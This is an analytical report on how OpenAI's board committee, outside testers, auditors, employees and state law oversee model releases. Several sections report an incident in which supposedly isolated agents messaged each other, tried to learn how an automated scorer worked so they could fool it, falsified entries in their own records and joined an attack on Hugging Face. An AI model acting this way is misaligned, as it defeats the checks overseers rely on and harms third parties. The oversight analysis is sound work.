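OpenAI expanded its outside testing. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested o1 and its preview version. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI went further in November 2026 and began letting staff from four outside organizations work inside the company.

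In response to the last recommendation, OpenAI said it would build an integrated safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", and that the SSC would approve the framework. If OpenAI had done this as described, it would have changed who holds power over releases, because the directors would have set the standard in advance and the chief executive would have had to meet it.

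The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the closest match to the framework OpenAI described in 2024. Its standard for safeguards does not seem clearly defined, and leadership approves changes to the framework. The SSC may have approved the 2025 version without OpenAI announcing it, or OpenAI may have meant a different document. Either way, the published rules do not give the committee the approval role that OpenAI described.

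### The committee's record to the end of 2025

The committee's first known review was of o1. OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether the model was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. OpenAI announced this four days after releasing o1's preview version and did not say whether the review came before or after the release. It wrote that the committee "will become" independent, so if the review came before the release, Altman was probably still a member.

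Altman wanted a quick launch, and staff had reportedly objected to it. He was therefore an interested party in the discussion if he took part. Kolter and Nakasone may have been right to defend the evaluations afterwards, but no public account shows whether the committee heard from the staff who objected.

In February 2025, OpenAI described the committee in two sentences of a document for the governments gathering for the Paris AI summit. The first gave the date the committee was formed, and the second stated that it oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The document was supposed to show progress on OpenAI's commitments, but it included no examples of reviews and no count of meetings.

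In November 2025, just after the state agreements made the committee's oversight a central condition of OpenAI's new structure, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

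Kolter also said the committee's concerns include the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. This is broader than the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm on a large scale. It suggests that the committee could object to a release like the flattering GPT-4o update, which the framework did not cover. The committee was already independent when that update was released in April 2025, but there is no sign that it reviewed the update.

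### Two formal requests for delay

On 12 May 2026, six months after that interview, Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring.

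Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that anyone above the chief executive has slowed a release at OpenAI. He had some interest in showing that the committee worked, but company records would show whether the requests existed, so a false answer would have been easy to expose. Not For Private Gain, which is not inclined to favor OpenAI, accepted the testimony and marked the company as compliant on this point.

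The committee gained its power in September 2024, so the testimony covers about 20 months. OpenAI released at least eight notable models in that time, including o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The two formal requests and the larger number of informal delays in that period suggest that the committee reads the material it receives.

Kolter's mention of a "final review" may be more informative than the count, because OpenAI has no published rule that the committee must review a model before launch. If the committee routinely does, practice has moved closer to requiring its approval than the framework suggests, and a director who has not finished reading can delay a launch by asking for more data. The SAG cannot do this, because leadership may decide without it.

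Kolter did not name the models, give reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted, so a two-day delay would count the same as a two-month one. The lack of pushback may mean that executives take the committee seriously, or that no request has yet been disruptive enough to be worth resisting. In the interview and again in court, Kolter spoke of requesting a delay, whereas OpenAI's announcement gave the committee authority to impose one. The distinction would matter only if executives refused a request, and there is no public case in which they have.

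### The committee in the summer and autumn of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a harder problem for the committee, because the important decisions were about testing and had nothing to do with a release. Not For Private Gain's report sets out a sequence:

- **12 May:** OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, begin communicating on an improvised message board.
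- **27 June:** Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it is "not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crash an internal server.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations after a repair.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an attack on its systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.

A worried director could have asked for a pause at several points, most obviously between 27 June and 7 July. The committee's remit covers the safety of model development as well as release, so it had reason to ask. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the incident. If nobody did, the briefing rules are probably the reason. OpenAI had promised briefings on evaluations for major releases and periodic briefings on safety and security, but had stated no duty to report an incident at once.

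OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident. This is sensible, but the committee may have to examine whether its own members received warnings and how they responded.

The committee's part in Astra's release has to be inferred. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September did not mention the board. According to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian), the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If the final review that Kolter described in May is a regular practice, the committee presumably reviewed the first Critical model before anyone could buy it. The TechCrunch report also said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its approach to safety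 since those incidents.

OpenAI has also not said whether the committee played any part in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. That decision and the August pause both came after Kolter's testimony, so neither of the two formal requests he described can relate to them. The committee may have asked for data that contributed to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1, or safety staff may have withdrawn the model before the directors had anything to review.

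At least some employees regard the committee as the place to take a complaint. In October three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They explained that they were writing to these bodies "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Before the dismissals, Mikita Balesni had also been discussing work on model monitoring with board members. Directors therefore get some information from outside leadership's briefings, though the dismissals may have made other employees more reluctant to provide it.

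### Who sits on it now

In the latest known change, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked on how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who built it.

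Ammon News reported Christiano's appointment under the headline *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), which is a little unfair but understandable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Christiano also wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and named slowing development as one measure a company can take.

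The committee now appears to have five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI last listed D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman together in September 2024. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025, and no departures have been announced. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, do not seem to be on the committee.

Christiano's arrival improves the committee in two ways. First, it now has a second member who can judge technical evidence. Kolter is an expert on attacks against models, while Christiano is an expert on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as happened in the July incident. Second, Christiano, like Kolter, appears to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

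### Directors with two jobs

The other three members also sit on the company's board, where they deal with its revenue, fundraising and competitors. As committee members, they are supposed to set those concerns aside. Not For Private Gain calls the near-total overlap between the two boards one of the nonprofit's most significant obstacles to independent oversight. If a launch is tied to a funding round, as Fortune reported of o1, a director who has been working on the terms of the round would find it hard to ignore them when judging the safety evidence.

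Defenders of the dual role can fairly reply that the state agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so in law the two roles don't conflict on these decisions. Directors who know the business may also spot that a launch is being rushed for commercial reasons. A committee made up entirely of outsiders could know less, which was the earlier board's problem.

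The answer is legally sound, but a legal duty to ignore money is difficult to enforce because a director may not notice its influence. It would help if most of the committee's members had no seat on the company's board, but that is true of only two of the five.

Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of OpenAI's directors have interests that could affect their judgment, and gives the example of Vélez and Vince, who both run companies that are large OpenAI customers. This is a more serious problem for the full board than for the committee. But if a delay has to go to the full board, the directors' conflicts could also affect whether the committee can delay a release.

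### Part-time members without a staff

All the committee's members are part-time. Kolter runs a university department, and D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora when he was appointed to the committee in 2024. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI released Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Five people with other jobs would struggle to read the evidence on all these models closely, let alone check it.

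Staff could do much of that reading. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's role, particularly if the committee could hire people. Ten months later, Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff for overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away its money, but it had not appointed a chief executive.

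The campaign also objected to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. At the Musk trial, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers. He indicated that it did not, and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is "a grantmaking organization". The campaign inferred that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an answer about research staff. Still, Taylor had once chaired the committee, and the question gave him an obvious opportunity to mention it.

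The committee can call on OpenAI's researchers, and the state agreements oblige the company to supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. OpenAI could argue that the committee therefore doesn't need its own researchers. This arrangement is enough for most purposes, since the company's engineers know the models better than any outsider would. But it fails when the engineers' managers want to launch and the directors suspect that the evidence is thin, which is the situation the committee exists for. Two or three analysts who answered only to Kolter could read the raw test results and tell the members which questions to ask, and the cost would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size.

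### Secrecy

Confidential meetings let staff admit to a problem without it reaching the press, and let committee members discuss a weakness in a model's safeguards without revealing it to attackers. Executives may also give way more readily if outsiders won't know about it.

None of this explains why OpenAI can't publish how often the committee has delayed a release. Kolter gave the number in open court, apparently without harm. A yearly count of reviews, requests for more data and formal delays would let outsiders see whether the committee was still active and whether it had stopped objecting as competition increased.

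Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", so outsiders don't know how far the committee's powers extend. OpenAI also hasn't published the board resolution that defines those powers, or the contract that is supposed to give the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety. If that contract works as the campaign describes, the committee may already have something close to a duty to approve, which the Preparedness Framework lacks.

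### Whether the directors would use it

If the committee asked for a delay and the chief executive refused, the board could reverse the release decision. If he ignored that too, the remaining step would be to dismiss him. Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance called by Musk's side, testified at the Musk trial that boards have a particular responsibility to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He said it is appropriate to dismiss one who does not advance the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyer also asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept that conduct. This seems a sound account of a board's duty, but when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned to the job.

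The committee's power to request a delay is more modest than the board's power of dismissal, but it is more usable because a delay is far easier to sustain. A delay doesn't threaten anyone's job, and employees are unlikely to rebel over a launch that moves by three weeks. Executives would also find it awkward to explain to a regulator or a court why they had ignored their own safety committee. These reasons probably explain the lack of pushback that Kolter described.

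Individual members can act without a majority only by resigning. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify from outside. Outsiders can verify very little of what the committee does. They could verify the public resignation of a member who had just put the risk of losing control of AI at 15% over three years, and OpenAI's executives presumably know this when Christiano asks for more data.

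## Outside testers, audits and staff who object

When Christiano or another director asks for more data about a model, OpenAI's own staff supply it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive rely on the same staff, who may be short of time, committed to a launch date or wrong. Auditors and outside testers can check the staff's work, but OpenAI decides how much they see. Colleagues can also object to it, though they too are employed by OpenAI.

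### Audits and safety drills

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations and the related safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the method. The SAG would set how often audits took place, and the chief executive or the board could also request one.

The board's right to ask for an audit was potentially valuable because it offered directors evidence from outside management. OpenAI weakened that right in the same section by sending every audit decision through the usual chain of approval. This seems to mean the chief executive could refuse an audit of his own staff's results unless the directors insisted.

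A tester looks for dangerous abilities in a model, while an auditor checks whether the company measured and reported them correctly. GPT-4o was a good candidate for an audit because it had two conflicting persuasion results. An auditor could have examined them and told the board whether the flaw that OpenAI blamed for the higher one was real.

The 2023 framework was in force for 16 months, during which OpenAI published scorecards for GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI does not appear to have published an audit of either or named an auditor. It may have arranged audits privately, or it may have found nobody suitable, a possibility that both of the framework's example scenarios allowed for.

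The 2025 framework contains no general promise to audit capability results. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders attack the safeguards if it thinks this is warranted and good testers are available. OpenAI makes both judgments, so it could release a model rated High without any outside check and still comply with the framework.

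OpenAI has kept one firmer commitment, which is to require regular third-party audits of its security controls for High models. It also says it will periodically publish summaries of the findings. These audits cover theft and intrusion, so directors could not use them to judge whether a model's refusals work. The closest known example of an audit in this area followed the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Auditors hired under the White House accord of September 2026 may eventually do more.

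Under the 2023 framework, the SAG was also to call for safety drills at least once a year. Staff would rehearse a fast-moving emergency and work out good "default" responses in advance, including how to withstand pressure from the business or the company's culture. At least one drill should have taken place before April 2025, but there is no public account of any. In 2025 OpenAI gave drills a lower priority, saying it preferred to attack and assess its safeguards continuously.

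That explanation is only partly convincing, because continuous attacks on the safeguards don't test how staff respond, as a drill would. In late June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. A drill might have taught them to stop it first and investigate afterwards. In August, OpenAI adopted a similar default, with a 30-minute limit for clearing a top-priority alert.

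### Outside testers before a release

OpenAI has used outside testers regularly. In questionnaire answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said these assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI tested one version and released another, but not METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 than with o1. Testers who receive the final model a few days before launch may not learn much about it.

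Outside testers also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information for its evaluation of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and in return reviewed METR's report before publication. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But it warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and so asked them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

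That warning describes a trade-off between access and freedom to publish. Testers can learn far more if they see the model's private reasoning, but the company then has a say over what they publish. With only public access, they can publish anything but may miss the most important evidence. METR disclosed the terms of its access, so readers could discount the report if they wanted to. A director could read the full findings without these restrictions if somebody passed them on.

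OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal practice in computer security, where early publication would help attackers, but for a release decision it means that the public may read about a weakness only after the model is on sale.

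No outside tester is publicly known to have stopped or delayed an OpenAI release. Testers' findings may have led to fixes, and may have been part of the data that the board's Safety and Security Committee was waiting for when it held up models. But when OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety cited two evaluations and did not credit either to an outsider. Under the 2025 framework, testers only provide evidence, so OpenAI could release a model even if METR told it the day before launch that the model was too dangerous.

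### Six days at OpenAI

The deepest outside look at OpenAI's models came after an attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine how its agents had behaved during the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms on which they worked.

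The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back after their first draft raised questions about the data, and again after their second draft pointed out gaps. For the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and reasoned) that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They also interviewed nine researchers.

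The investigators added several findings to the public account. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers, as people had first supposed. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. These faked entries matter for every release decision because OpenAI's monitoring relies on such records.

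The terms of the visit limited what the investigators could conclude:

- OpenAI chose the period they studied, from 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope, so the report does not judge whether managers responded properly to early warnings.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.
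- The volume of data forced the investigators to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Its staff also admitted that concern about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their judgment calls while drafting and editing the report, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide whether outside testers are invited back.

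The terms were better than those for GPT-5 in one respect. The investigators could freely describe the scope of their work, and they stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers could therefore tell roughly how much the company's editing mattered.

METR has since asked for more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations need, among other things, the ability to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Without such access, outsiders can describe what agents did but can only guess why training produced that behaviour.

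METR published the report on 26 August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later and released Astra on 3 September. No public evidence links those decisions to the report, which concerned other models.

### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which between them would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI also published protocols for the work, covering disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication.

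The access is narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can use some internal models and study some training processes, but they cannot read employees' Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's terms cover only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

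That last rule weakens the programme most as a check on releases. Assessors most need to hear from employees who think a test went badly and whose managers disagree, but those employees would know that management will learn of the conversation before it properly starts. OpenAI has some reason for the rule, since assessors could otherwise collect secrets unrelated to their work. It said that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that there is a process for getting a company statement on things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

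Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that the programme existed and thought the four choices credible, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. Even the narrow version puts outsiders close to unreleased models, where problems like the one in July begin, and earlier testers rarely got that close. But it does not let them explore freely, which is how employees learn things that nobody thought to put in a report.

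### What employees can see and say

Employees already have the access that outsiders want. Any employee can request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's advice, so an engineer who ran a test can check whether the summary matches the results. But employees have to know to ask, and a summary could leave out a disagreement within the SAG.

An employee who thinks OpenAI has broken the framework, or is applying it badly, can report this under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" such reports and to take proportionate corrective action if it finds them justified. The framework does not specify who investigates, whether the launch waits in the meantime or whether the directors are told. These details determine whether the policy is useful when the complaint is that the chief executive accepted too much risk.

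OpenAI adopted that policy after Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize it, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made the complaint about Microsoft's tests in India, had refused to sign. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Outsiders rely on several accounts of OpenAI's safety practices from people whom those promises could have silenced.

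### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, at about the same time, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang was a program manager who had helped lead the work on safety cases.

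OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

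The three describe separate reasons, which they say OpenAI gave them when it dismissed them:

- **Korbak** said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said he heard in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
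- **Wang** said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Wang's inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, had kept his managers informed and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also denied leaking to The Information, which on 1 September had published an article about an Astra technique that raised security concerns. They argued that the leak had undermined their work.

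#### What is established about METR

OpenAI invited METR in, and both sides agree that Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR's report shows that OpenAI staff shared a great deal with the investigators by design, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Nobody has published what OpenAI thinks Korbak improperly told METR. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

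OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. Korbak's account is therefore probably right, though OpenAI may have had other reasons that it did not give him.

The company could have a sound case. Information about an unreleased technique had leaked a month earlier, rivals would pay a lot for such details, and publishing the evidence could expose the same information again. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once. There is also some evidence that it tolerates open disagreement. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition calling for slower frontier development, and there is no report that it punished them. OpenAI said in an internal memo, which it shared with NPR, that it strongly agreed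 with the three researchers' recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The researchers' strongest point, whatever OpenAI's motive, is their claim that the company was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that conduct that was normal in September had become grounds for dismissal in October. If that is true, a colleague who now has to brief METR cannot tell what is safe to say, and will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing secrets by publishing its rules for contact with outside evaluators, as the three asked.

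The dismissals also removed people whose knowledge bears directly on releases. Korbak had worked on why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI acknowledged on the day it released Astra. Others at the company presumably understand the problem too, but fewer people could now tell a director if an official explanation were wrong.

### Which routes reach the board

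A concern about a launch can reach OpenAI's directors in several ways, most of which go through people with a stake in the launch.

| Route | Who handles it first | Does it reach the directors? |
|---|---|---|
| SAG recommendation | Chief executive or delegate | Only if they ask for it |
| Briefings on major releases | Company leadership | Yes, but leadership presents the evidence |
| Raising Concerns Policy | Not specified in the framework | Not guaranteed |
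| Outside testers' reports | OpenAI staff, who check for confidential material | Once published, if not before |
| Direct contact with committee members | Nobody | Yes |

Only direct contact with directors avoids the decision-makers. Balesni's talks with board members show that employees below the executive level do use this route, but his dismissal makes it look riskier. The three researchers mention a rumour inside the company that their dismissal had something to do with sharing a memo written for the board. They say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, and the company has not publicly confirmed it. If the memo played a part, it would matter a great deal whether it was passed to an outsider or shown to a director when executives wanted to keep it back.

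The board could make these routes safer with powers it already has. It could order an outside test of a disputed result before a launch. It could also require the committee's consent before OpenAI dismisses anyone who has recently brought the committee a safety concern. The committee would not need to agree with the concern, only to see the evidence of misconduct that OpenAI says it has, and it could keep that evidence private.

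## State agreements, laws and government requests

When OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, nobody outside the company could enforce it. Since 2025, two state attorneys general, a California law and a European law have given some of OpenAI's promises legal force. In June 2026, federal officials delayed an OpenAI model without clear legal power to do so. For a release, the most important question is whether an outsider can act before the model goes on sale.

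| | Who can act | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| State agreements (October 2025) | The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and the attorneys general through the courts | The committee can stop it; the attorneys general would mostly act afterwards |
| California's AI safety law (January 2026) | California's attorney general | Fines afterwards |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines and possible withdrawal in Europe, mostly afterwards |
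| Request over GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Federal officials, informally | Delayed it by about two weeks |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None directly |

### The agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed having a for-profit company run the whole business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health and education. The nonprofit would have kept no more influence than a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The Safety and Security Committee was a committee of the nonprofit's board, so it would presumably have lost its power over releases.

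The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and negotiated terms with them over the following months. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the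 plan.

Under the new structure, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares that lets its board appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this power to remove directors they think care too much about the mission. The limit prevents them from removing most of the board at once, but a few removals might make the remaining directors more cautious.

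#### The power to halt a release

The two agreements describe the committee's power in almost the same words. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC can order safety measures, and these can go as far as stopping a model from being released. It can do this even when the model is within the risk limits that would normally let OpenAI launch it.

The Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release is separate from the Preparedness Framework. For example, if a new model scores below High in every tracked category, the framework requires no special safeguards, but the committee can still stop the launch if it thinks the model encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The chief executive can approve changes to the framework, but those changes cannot reduce the committee's power. The OpenAI Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material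 change to the committee's authority.

The Foundation and the company also agreed to a separate clause that may go further, in which they promise to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Such a right would mean that a release needed the committee's approval. However, the right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and neither that practice nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's powers was ever made public.

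The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, mentioned a "final review" in court, which suggests that the committee's role in practice was close to approval. OpenAI must also give the contract to California's attorney general, so at least one outsider should know what it contains.

#### Kolter's position and the directors' duties

The chair of the SSC must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The agreements name Kolter as the first chair under the new structure and let Kolter attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. Kolter also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors and any additional safety information it gives them. This is far more than the directors had in 2022, but if a warning from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) never reaches those directors, the agreements do not ensure that Kolter sees it.

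On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its mission with shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's rule is hard to enforce, but it also protects directors who vote to delay a profitable launch, because they can cite it to investors who object.

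The rule covers the company's board and the SSC. It does not mention the chief executive, Sam Altman, in his executive role, although he decides on releases under the Preparedness Framework. He may therefore still consider the commercial cost of a delay, but the directors who check his decision may not.

The agreements also give the Foundation a reason to want the company to grow, because it holds a warrant for extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the committee towards speed. The concern seems slight for a single launch, since a three-week delay hardly matters over 15 years, but it is more serious for a long pause in development, which might let a rival take the lead.

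OpenAI also agreed that the company would follow its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping that promise would stop far more than a single model release. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the company.

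#### Who can enforce the agreements

Only the two attorneys general can enforce the state agreements. The California memorandum applies only to its parties, so users, employees and rival companies cannot sue under it. A San Francisco court would settle disputes. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, but it can rewrite the Preparedness Framework at any time.

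Under the California agreement, senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move of its headquarters out of California. This notice requirement does not cover model releases. GPT-6 Astra was released 27 days after its first Critical warning, so a whole review could take place between two quarterly meetings.

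If the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, an attorney general could in principle argue in court that its members had breached their duty. That would be difficult to prove if the directors had read the evidence and made a judgment, and the case would probably not be decided before the launch. Attorneys general are therefore better placed to stop OpenAI from weakening the committee than to block a particular model. Lawsuits are still a real threat, as California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, about two months after Astra went on sale.

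The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but failed. Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for delay is better evidence against Weissman's view, but it was not public when Weissman spoke. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit had lost a good deal of control compared with the old structure, but the result was much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

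### California's safety law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe how they protect their models from theft, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

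Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish and may not make misleading statements about doing so. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

The law does not require a licence or approval before release, so California cannot use it to hold back a model, though it can fine a developer afterwards. The developer also writes the framework that the state enforces, and can amend an inconvenient rule before a launch. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law as a very low floor, under which a company need only choose a plan, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

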